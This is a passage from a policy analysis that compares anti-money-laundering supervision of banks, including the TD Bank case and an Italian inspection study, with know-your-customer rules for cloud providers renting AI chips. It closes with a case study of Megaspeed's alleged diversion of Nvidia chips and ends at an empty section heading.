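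In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to file inaccurate cash reports and to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. It was the first national bank to plead guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy. Its American parent company pleaded guilty to related charges, and the two agreed to pay a criminal fine of $1,434,513,478 and forfeit $452,432,302, about $1.89 billion in all, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

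The regulators' penalties brought the total to about $3.1 billion (Fortune, 2024). ICIJ (2024), an organisation of investigative journalists, put FinCEN's share at $1.3 billion. The individual penalties add up to more than the total because agencies credited TD for some of its payments to other agencies. TD had not come forward voluntarily, but prosecutors reduced the criminal penalty by 20 percent for partial cooperation and improvements to its program.

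TD also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. The OCC barred TD's two American banks from growing beyond the roughly $434 billion in total assets they held on September 30, 2024. The cap hurts a bank that plans to expand but lets it serve its existing customers, so it is a more credible threat than closing a large bank.

### What inspections changed in Italy

Penalties like these are rare. FinCEN issued three civil penalties in fiscal 2025, to TD, a cash-transport company and a California casino. Most banks encounter the system through inspections. Some of the best evidence on whether inspections work comes from Gara and colleagues' study of 736 banks in Italy in 2012 and 2013.

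The authorities inspected 325 of these banks during the two years. Simply comparing them with the other banks would be misleading, because large banks file more reports and may also be more likely to be inspected. The researchers therefore measured how each inspected bank's reporting changed from the quarter before an inspection to the quarter after, and compared this with the change at uninspected banks. In their preferred analysis, they gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, type, region and earlier reporting.

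Italy's financial intelligence unit receives the reports and rates the risk of each one from 0 to 5. These ratings made it possible to check whether the extra reports were worth having.

| Measure | Estimated effect of an inspection |
|---|---|
| All reports, per bank per quarter | 3.6 more, about 18% of the average |
| Reports the unit rated 0 to 2 | 1.6 more |
| Reports the unit rated 3 to 5 | 1.7 more |
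| Share of reports rated 3 to 5 | No significant change |
| Chance that a bank filed at least one report in the quarter | Up 8 percentage points |

The unit received more weak reports, but also a larger number of useful ones, and the share of high-risk reports did not fall. It should have fallen if banks had just sent in weak reports to satisfy the inspectors. Larger banks responded more strongly, perhaps because they had more reputation to lose.

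The effect of an inspection was too small to distinguish from chance unless the authorities then took action, even if they only sent a letter of reprimand. They took action after 192 inspections, and the banks involved filed about four more reports a quarter than an inspection alone would explain. A bank that hears nothing after an inspection has little reason to think it should change. BIS would probably gain little from visiting data centers unless it was prepared to follow up on what it found.

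The study has weaknesses. The authorities did not choose which banks to inspect at random, so they may have picked banks that were about to improve anyway, although inspected and uninspected banks followed similar trends beforehand. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy or the intelligence unit, the bodies that carried out the inspections. The ratings in the study also measure how risky a report looked to officials, not whether it led to a conviction. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) partly addressed this last problem by adding data on what investigators did with the reports, and found that relevant reports increased too.

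Italian penalties have been fairly mild, so the results do not disprove Takáts's theory that excessive fines make banks report almost everyone. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recently found the penalties limited and not dissuasive enough, according to FStech's *Italy urged to strengthen money laundering enforcement by global watchdog*. The study shows that moderate pressure can improve reporting, but not what Italian banks would do if they feared a penalty like TD's.

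### Weak reports and unwanted customers

There is some evidence that banks report defensively. Italian banks marked about 65 percent of their reports as high-risk, while the intelligence unit gave that rating to only about 50 percent. After an inspection, banks raised the share they marked as high-risk by seven percentage points, but the unit's ratings showed no clear improvement. Gara and colleagues suggest that these banks may have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look as though they were.

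Penalties may matter more in the United States. Gara and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden, which compared the effects of letting banks use more judgement about risk in the Netherlands and the United States. Dutch supervisors relied on educating banks, and reports became more informative. US supervisors relied on harsh sanctions, and banks filed more reports, but these were no more informative. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

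The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Together they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At banks that kept track, a median of about 4 percent of reports led to further questions from law enforcement. But investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so the survey probably understates how often they use the reports. The survey also comes from an industry that wants to file fewer reports.

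Banks can also protect themselves by de-risking, which means dropping whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. The GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) and estimated that about 80 percent had closed accounts over money-laundering risks between 2014 and 2016. A similar share had limited or refused accounts for types of customers they considered high-risk. Many of these closures may have been justified, since smugglers use banks in the region, but local businesses that handle a lot of cash also had trouble getting accounts.

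Charities have had similar problems. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) surveyed American nonprofits that work abroad and found that two-thirds had difficulties with their banks. Delayed transfers affected 37 percent of the organisations, and closed accounts affected 6 percent. Counting closed accounts therefore misses most of the burden, since an aid group that waits weeks for a transfer still has its account.

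The people harmed by de-risking usually have little influence over the bank or its regulator. A small money-transfer company may lose its account because it earns the bank only a few thousand dollars a year, and its customers then pay more to send money to relatives. In cloud computing, those harmed would likely be small companies in Southeast Asia and firms with a minority Chinese shareholder.

### Does the reporting system reduce crime?

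In *Collaborative Gatekeepers* (2016), Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels argue that lawmakers could get earlier warnings from gatekeepers other than banks by using the reporting model in anti-money-laundering law. Most financial laws punish gatekeepers that knew of a client's fraud or were negligent about it, which gives them a reason to avoid finding out. Under anti-money-laundering law, a bank can report a suspicion without proving it and is protected from lawsuits by the customer. The government then decides whether to investigate.

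This argument is convincing when a bank has already noticed something suspicious. A compliance officer who has doubts about an account can file a report instead of having to either accuse the customer or keep quiet. But HSBC and TD saved money by monitoring less, and legal protection for reports made no difference for transactions that TD's software never examined. Cloud providers would therefore need a duty to monitor, a safe way to report, and examiners who test whether the monitoring works.

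In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimates that the whole system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. Pol acknowledges that the underlying data are poor, but even if the system's effect were ten times his estimate, it would still be less than 1 percent.

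But anti-money-laundering rules can hurt criminals without seizing their money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, American rules made it hard for traffickers to deposit large amounts of cash in the United States, so Colombian cartels smuggled dollars into Mexico and sold them to brokers at a discount. Seizure figures would not include the money the cartels lost this way. But the dollars still reached the United States through HSBC, so the American controls had moved much of the problem to a country with weaker ones. Controls on rented chips could also raise costs for Chinese companies while pushing them towards less careful providers.

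Nobody can measure how much laundering the system prevents, because successful launderers do not appear in the statistics. Suppose official figures show that police caught 200 launderers one year and 300 the next. If the true number of launderers rose from 2,000 to 6,000, the share caught fell from 10 to 5 percent, but if it dropped to 1,000, the share rose to 30 percent. Estimates of the total amount laundered are very rough. Gara and colleagues quote a United Nations range of 2 to 5 percent of the world's economic output.

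The HSBC and TD cases have a similar limitation, because both banks got caught. The cases show how a bank can underfund a program that looks adequate on paper, but not how many other banks do the same. The Italian study avoids part of this problem by comparing banks with one another, though it too relies on the reports that banks chose to file. Experiments with test customers can avoid the problem because the researchers already know which customers a careful firm should refuse.

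## What a cloud provider can see and may lawfully report

When a bank suspects a customer, it has a record of the suspicious payments, and federal law protects it from lawsuits if it reports them. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses, but it often knows little about who owns the customer or what the computing is for. An American provider may also break a privacy law if it volunteers what it does know to BIS.

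### What a provider's records show

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six providers about the data they collect. The table is based on their findings.

| Record | What it shows | Whether a customer can disguise it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, payment card, internet address and device language | Who the customer appears to be | Often, since the customer supplies or controls most of them |
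| Billing records of chips and hours | How much computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Which chips work together, and roughly how hard | Partly, by computing less efficiently |
| Readings from inside the servers, such as how busy each chip is | The type of work and the computing actually done | Partly, by computing less efficiently |
| The customer's code and data | What the customer is building | Providers do not normally look |

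Providers already collect everything in the table except code and data, though only some take readings from inside the servers.

Billing records are enough to estimate a customer's total computing. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time the customer had them, and the share of that speed that programs usually reach. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Suppose a customer runs 760 of them, roughly the number that reaches the November 2026 threshold, for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed. The total is

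760 × 989 trillion × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. This customer would need more than ten years to do that much computing, so the November rule covers far smaller projects than the order did.

Training a large model also leaves a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips run at a nearly constant rate and exchange data in regular ways, with little traffic to the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite software, trained on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster, that told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers had run most of those jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the software might do worse in a commercial data center.

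Even 95 percent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are large training runs, and its software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. The software would flag 19 of the training runs along with 499 other jobs.

Heim and colleagues were mainly concerned with the safety of advanced AI models, for which the type of work a customer runs matters a great deal. Under the November rule, the type of work matters mostly when a customer claims the exemption for recommender systems. Otherwise, the harder question is who ultimately owns the customer, and the provider may know that only from the customer's own documents.

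For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the extra checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Welch and Fist (2024), in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, point out that a customer rich enough to train a leading model can also pay for false identification and shell companies. But the provider can afford to investigate. Even if an investigator's report cost $50,000, that would be a small expense on a $100 million contract. At this scale, the main obstacle may be that the provider does not want to pay for a report that could lose it the contract.

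### Encryption, resellers and split accounts

Many providers offer confidential computing, in which the chip seals off a customer's code and data so that even the provider cannot read them. The provider can still count the chips and measure how long they run and how much power they use, so confidential computing does little to hide the size of a project. But it stops the provider from checking whether a model has a military purpose. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology will eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work, such as which data they trained a model on, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

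Cloud providers can see less about who uses their chips when they rent them to resellers. If a reseller rents 2,000 chips, the provider's bills show the total but not whether one company or fifty are using them. Traffic between the servers can help, because chips that constantly exchange data are probably working for the same company. This traffic can also reveal that one customer has opened several accounts with the same provider.

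One provider's records cannot reveal that a customer is dividing its work among several providers. The providers would have to compare records, and Heim and colleagues warn that such exchanges between competitors could raise antitrust problems. They argue that regulators can make splitting impractical by setting the threshold just above the computing used for the largest existing models. Each new generation usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each.

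BIS set its threshold much lower, so a customer needs only a few providers to rent thousands of chips without a licence. But unlike a limit on total operations, a limit on TPP restricts how fast a customer can compute, so the customer gains nothing by training part of a model with one provider and then moving to the next.

### What Microsoft did not look at

Providers also promise not to look at some of the data they could see. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its Azure cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened another review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the evidence supported parts of The Guardian's report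 and that Microsoft had disabled some of its storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, and did not read the customer's files. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft's business records were therefore enough to support parts of the story once journalists had told the company where to look. Microsoft had not drawn the same conclusion from its earlier review. A provider cannot easily give up its privacy commitments, since few companies would store trade secrets with a provider that read them. But these commitments are less of an obstacle to finding out who owns a customer, because that information is more likely to be in contracts and payment records than in the customer's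 files.

### The law against volunteering information

If an American provider concludes from its payment records that a tenant probably has a Chinese parent company, its lawyers may advise it not to tell BIS. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies can disclose about their users. It covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a network, which describes most cloud computing.

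The Act distinguishes the contents of an account from records about the customer. Contents include messages and files, and probably code and training data. A provider generally may not disclose them to anyone. Customer records include names, payments, internet addresses and hours of use. A provider may give these to a private company, but generally not to a government agency. For example, the Act would allow a provider to tell a market researcher how many chips a customer rents, but not to volunteer the same figure to BIS.

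The Act makes exceptions for disclosures made with the customer's consent, in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or as needed to run the provider's service or protect its own rights or property. A provider may also give the police contents that it came across by accident and appear to concern a crime, but there is no such exception for customer records. None of these exceptions clearly covers a suspicion about who owns a tenant.

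The government can demand customer information that the law bars a provider from volunteering. BIS can use a subpoena to obtain basic details such as the customer's name, address, means of payment and length of service. More detailed records usually require a court order, and the customer's content usually requires a warrant. Kris (2026), in *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act*, notes that a nondisclosure order can also stop the provider from telling the customer about the demand. But BIS has to know which customer to ask about, which it would have learned from a voluntary report.

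A provider can avoid much of the problem by requiring customers to agree in the contract that it may share their identity and usage with BIS. A front company might then go elsewhere, which would also be useful to the provider. A court could doubt that a customer had consented to a clause buried in long standard terms, so a separate signature would be safer. Foreign operators, which run many of the data centers that the November rule covers, may not be subject to the Act, but they have to consider their own countries' privacy laws and their contracts.

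A provider is probably most at risk of a lawsuit when its report is wrong. To sue, a company would have to explain its ownership to an American court, which would be difficult for a real front company but not for an innocent Singaporean company that lost business over the mistake. The law therefore discourages providers most from reporting uncertain cases, which banks can report without fear of being sued if they are wrong.

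### The Cloud Security Act

In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026), from Gottheimer's office.

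Reporting under the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) would be voluntary, because the bill adds exceptions to a ban on disclosure, which permit reports without requiring them. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives describes the bill as providing "exceptions for notifications" to the government and cites the parts of the Stored Communications Act that list the existing exceptions.

Moolenaar described the bill differently, saying in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026) that it "will require" providers to protect their products by verifying users' identities. That description better fits an earlier draft by Gottheimer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), dated January 11, would have ordered the Commerce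 Department to make American providers verify their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to notify the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency if a customer was associated with certain foreign entities. A permission may be easier to pass than a requirement because it costs providers nothing.

It would also achieve less, because removing the risk of a privacy lawsuit would barely affect whether a provider reports an anchor tenant. Almost all the cost of reporting such a tenant is lost profit. The bill would be more useful to a provider that already wants to report a small tenant, and it would prevent a provider that didn't report from blaming the privacy law.

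The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on June 30, with Moolenaar as the only cosponsor. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The customer-identification rule of January 2024

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) had already proposed to make identity checks compulsory. It drew on two executive orders, President Trump's January 2021 order to stop foreign hackers from using American servers and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The proposal applied to American companies that rent out computing infrastructure and covered free trials.

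Providers would have had to establish whether each customer and its beneficial owners (roughly, the people banks must identify as owning or controlling a company) were American. If they all were, the rule would not have applied. For a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses from which the customer used the service, and verify the customer's identity before opening the account. It would also have had to set a procedure for accounts it could not verify and keep its records for two years after the customer left.

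The proposal was stricter on resellers than the November 2026 rule is. It would have required an American provider to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification program and to send the Commerce Department a copy within ten days of a request. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed a problem would have had 30 days to end the relationship. Each year, the provider would also have had to tell the department how many foreign customers it had failed to identify and when it would close their accounts.

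Providers also had to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with potential uses in hacking. The report would give the customer's identity and security practices, the estimated number of operations, the training dates and the chip type. The duty depended on "knowledge" as the EAR define it, so providers were again tempted not to look. In one of the department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. It would then have to report on a business in which it owned shares. Heim and colleagues warn that such close ties create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

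If a provider had a good program for detecting and preventing abuse, the department could exempt it from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs. Officials would consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared data with other companies in an industry consortium. They could also assess providers' compliance every year and request audits.

i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule's definition of covered services had no coherent scope and that providers could not tell what an adequate "risk-based" program would require. It also argued that the rule ignored who in the market actually has access to customer information. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the rule's goal but predicted that the rule would be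 ineffective, make American providers less competitive and create new privacy risks.

Some of these complaints were fair. A French company renting one small server would have gone through the same basic checks as one renting 20,000 AI chips. Welch and Fist add that an American cloud company often competes with the foreign AI developers whose training it would have had to monitor. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, report that French experts warned President Macron about privacy and trade secrets. They also expected providers to depend on what customers told them about matters such as past security breaches. But providers now have less guidance on identifying customers than the rule they criticised would have given.

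Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none appeared. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs, but his own 2021 order on identity checks did not depend on Biden's. A year later, Gottheimer's draft would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to write the regulations.

### A narrower and deeper check

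*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checking far fewer customers much more thoroughly. The threshold for checks would start at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, and officials would review it regularly. The scheme would also cover American customers. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could see when a customer was approaching the threshold and check that customer before it was reached.

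Cloud providers would ask customers for the names of their directors, board members and beneficial owners, and check them against government registries. They would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer would sublet it. They would have to report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include being on the Entity List, an unclear source of money, directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern, or large data transfers to such a country.

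For export controls, Egan and Heim's approach has a clear advantage over the 2024 proposal, because providers would report suspicious ownership whether or not the customer was training a model useful for hacking. But its threshold is too high for the present rules and would miss a Chinese company renting 800 H100s. BIS could combine Egan and Heim's checks with its own lower threshold. Providers would then investigate more customers, but still only a small fraction of their accounts.

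### How far the comparison with banks holds

The cloud is easier to supervise than banking because it has few large customers and providers. Allison and Triolo say Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure in 2024, so a few permanent inspectors could cover much of it. But no agency has such inspectors, and many of the riskier contracts are with small operators abroad. For comparison, the president's 2024 budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN alone, according to Egan and Heim, not including the examiners who visit banks.

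Customers can also leave American cloud providers more easily than American banks. A company that needs dollars has trouble avoiding American banks, and more than 160 national financial intelligence units exchange information about money laundering. No similar network exists for computing, and Huawei and Alibaba compete with American clouds in some countries. Welch and Fist's article compares American control over advanced chips to the central role of the dollar. The November rule uses the chips to reach foreign providers, but the threat works more slowly. A bank that loses access to dollars is in trouble the next day, while a data center that can no longer buy American chips can keep renting out its old ones for years.

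| | Banks | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Must report suspected crime | No general duty, though the five-country exemption comes with some reporting |
| Immunity | Federal law protects them from lawsuits over reports | No comparable protection, and a voluntary report may be illegal |
| Secrecy | Must not tell the customer about a report | No automatic ban, but a court can order silence about a government demand |
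| Dedicated inspector | Bank examiners | None, since BIS polices all dual-use exports |
| Number of firms | Thousands in the United States | Three dominate the world market, alongside many smaller firms |
| Ease of moving to a foreign rival | Hard for customers who need dollars | Easier, though most rivals also want American chips |

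## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, acquired billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia and rented much of their computing power to the Chinese company Alibaba. US officials suspect that it may have diverted some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no charges are public. Megaspeed could have caught a problem by checking its customers, Nvidia by checking Megaspeed, and BIS by checking both. Members of Congress have questioned some of the people involved, so outsiders know more than usual about how the checks worked.

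### Origin and purchases

Megaspeed began in 2023 as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with ties to state-backed investors. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that 7Road split off its overseas business in Singapore, which took the name Megaspeed. Company records listed Alice Huang as managing director for only the first eight months, and later named a Singaporean director based in Shanghai. But a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) describes Huang as chief executive in June 2025. A supplier checking Megaspeed would have had trouble establishing who ran it.

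Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases vary widely. According to Crypto News Navigator, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware by November 2025, including 136,000 AI chips. That is about $34,000 per chip. A letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published on December 2 cites nearly $12 billion in purchases between March 2024 and June 2025, which would buy about 355,000 chips at the same price.

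An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office put Megaspeed's 2024 purchases at nearly 2 percent of the supplier's worldwide data-center sales, or less than $3 billion. If the $12 billion figure is also right, Megaspeed bought more than $9 billion of hardware in the first half of 2025, far more than the customs records show. The $12 billion might include hardware that went to other countries or that Megaspeed ordered but never received. Even the lowest estimate is 136,000 chips, which, if all were H100s, would have about 180 times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence.

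Alibaba helped pay for this growth. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) compiles reporting by Reuters, Bloomberg and The Straits Times on Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Apex signed a services agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and prepaid up to $474 million that June. A person familiar with the deals told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, with assets as collateral.

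### Lawful renting and alleged diversion

Renting chips to Alibaba is legally very different from sending them to China. A separate question is whether Megaspeed was itself a Chinese company, in which case Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell to it.

| Conduct | US rules before November 2026 | Public evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting computing power in Southeast Asia to Alibaba | Lawful, as lawyers and officials generally understood them | Contracts and prepayments | Nvidia called it permitted cloud activity |
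| Selling chips to Megaspeed if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China | Licence required | The 7Road origin, and executives reportedly based in China | Nvidia said Megaspeed was owned and operated outside China |
| Sending the chips on to China | Licence required | Gaps between chips imported and chips in use | Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" of this |

The evidence of diversion is suggestive but weak. Cotton's letter, which draws on a published investigation, describes near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia. It also says US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. A company might leave chips boxed because it plans to smuggle them or because its building is behind schedule. Chips missing from a data center could also be in storage or in another country where Megaspeed was allowed to send them.

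Smuggling through the region does happen. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, equal to 0.3 percent of the value of Megaspeed's recorded imports. C4ADS discusses Megaspeed separately, as an example of opaque ownership.

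The ownership question may be easier to settle, since it depends on documents and on where managers work. Nvidia's spokesperson said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, but the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, and a company with no Chinese shareholders could still be run from Shanghai. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed's executives were mostly based in China, and employees in Singapore and Malaysia rarely saw them.

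### The investigation, 2024 to 2025

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. The joint statement gives no month. If the senators' dates are right, Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia's chips for at least several months after the department began investigating it.

In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, according to the joint statement. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers interviewed Alice Huang and carried out an end-use check, an inspection to see whether a buyer is using controlled goods as it should. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that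 Commerce paused its own inquiry at prosecutors' request.

Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. The investigation then went on for more than a year without any public result.

### The dispute of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for failing to restrict Megaspeed. He said that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months but that Commerce "has the pen", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026).

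Commerce and Justice replied on November 17 with their joint statement, which praised the "excellent work" of the Commerce Department under its secretary, Howard Lutnick. President Trump also defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. In Congress, Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, along with Apex and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In the rule, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would be or become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not say that any diversion had taken place. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues.

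Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that this would block AI chips. Most are made abroad, and BIS had left out a footnote that often extends a listing to foreign-made products containing US technology. A BIS spokesperson replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing does not by itself stop Megaspeed from renting out the chips it already has.

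Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang hours before the listing, after Trump intervened on his behalf. On December 1, Huang answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours. In his prepared statement, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), he said that to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. In Meeks's account, Huang did not identify Megaspeed as the source.

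Lutnick also faces questions from senators. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a log of the case, recorded no public charges or court filings as of December 1.

### Megaspeed's check on its customers

Better identity checks would probably have made no difference to Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba. Apex was registered at a building that Alibaba used, and company records named Alibaba as Apex's ultimate owner. Megaspeed had no reason to doubt whom it was serving, and no US rule then clearly required it to refuse.

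Megaspeed also had strong reasons to continue the service. An ordinary anchor tenant can take away a provider's future rent, but Apex had paid in advance and held collateral. If Megaspeed had stopped, it might have had to return hundreds of millions of dollars it had already spent on equipment. A provider in this position will find it hard to act as a gatekeeper under the November rule, which could require it to turn away the company that financed it.

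The collateral also makes it harder to distinguish renting chips from owning them. Apex had an agreement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, that used computing and networking equipment as security. In a default, Apex might have claimed that equipment, though taking possession of controlled chips would probably have required a licence. BIS could ask about such agreements when it reviews a provider, since they would not appear on a list of tenants.

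A know-your-customer scheme would offer no protection if Megaspeed itself diverted the chips, because such a scheme assumes that the custodian keeps them, though it may be careless about who uses them. If the custodian ships the chips away, only the supplier, the regulator or an informant is likely to notice. Megaspeed says it takes US export law "extremely seriously" and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Those lawyers work for Megaspeed, so a finding in its favour would be more persuasive if outsiders could count the chips.

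### Nvidia's check on Megaspeed

Nvidia could see how much Megaspeed ordered from it, and it could have learned about the 7Road connection from public records. From May 2025 it also knew that US investigators were interested. It had a financial reason to keep selling to Megaspeed, but a modest one for a company of its size. The $4.6 billion shown in customs records, spread over more than two years, equals about 3.5 percent of Nvidia's roughly $130 billion in revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

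It is hard to tell how carefully Nvidia checked Megaspeed. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. A year later, according to the House committee's Republican majority, Jensen Huang could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company, or why it had stopped.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Blackwell is the generation that includes the B200, so 50 chips would have about 15 percent of the computing power at the November threshold. Some tolerance is reasonable in a fleet of 136,000, where clerical errors are common. But if Nvidia ignored every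 gap of that size, a smuggler could take many small batches. The committee's majority chose what to include in the summary and may have left out testimony more favourable to Nvidia.

Teter's account conflicts with the official one on when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. The joint statement and Nvidia's spokesperson give the date as June 2025, but Teter testified that he directed the block in October. Nvidia may have put Megaspeed on a list in June and fully enforced the decision only later, or one of the accounts may be wrong. If October is right, Megaspeed could have kept buying for four months after the end-use check. According to Cotton's letter, though, Megaspeed had already stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer, in which case the block would have cost Nvidia little.

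A block on direct sales can also fail because much of Nvidia's hardware reaches customers through server manufacturers. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed received chips through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. Teter said that since November Nvidia had also blocked companies associated with Alice Huang's network, but that it might not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. A manufacturer unaware of the block could have kept filling those companies' orders.

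Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang may have affected how Nvidia treated a customer under investigation. Teter testified that he learned in 2025 that the two had met with two other Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer about a Singaporean investigation into Alice Huang. He understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was happening. Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the US government as a favour to her, he replied that one "must consider the possibility". Jensen Huang has said that he believes Nvidia complied with the law and that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information.

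In this case, Nvidia's compliance staff would have needed a way to take their concerns directly to the board. Taking compliance decisions away from sales staff would not have been enough, because the person with the possible conflict ran the company.

Nvidia's published accounts became less helpful at about the same time. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, it reported more than $23 billion in revenue billed to Singapore, 18 percent of its total, and noted that the products almost always went elsewhere. In the third quarter of the next fiscal year, it began to sort revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately. The senators argue in their letter that this obscured the sales. Nvidia said the new method gave a better picture of where its revenue came from. That is a reasonable defense, since billing addresses reveal little about the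 buyer and the EAR also use headquarters. But outsiders lost a figure that might have led them to ask about Singapore.

### BIS's check on both companies

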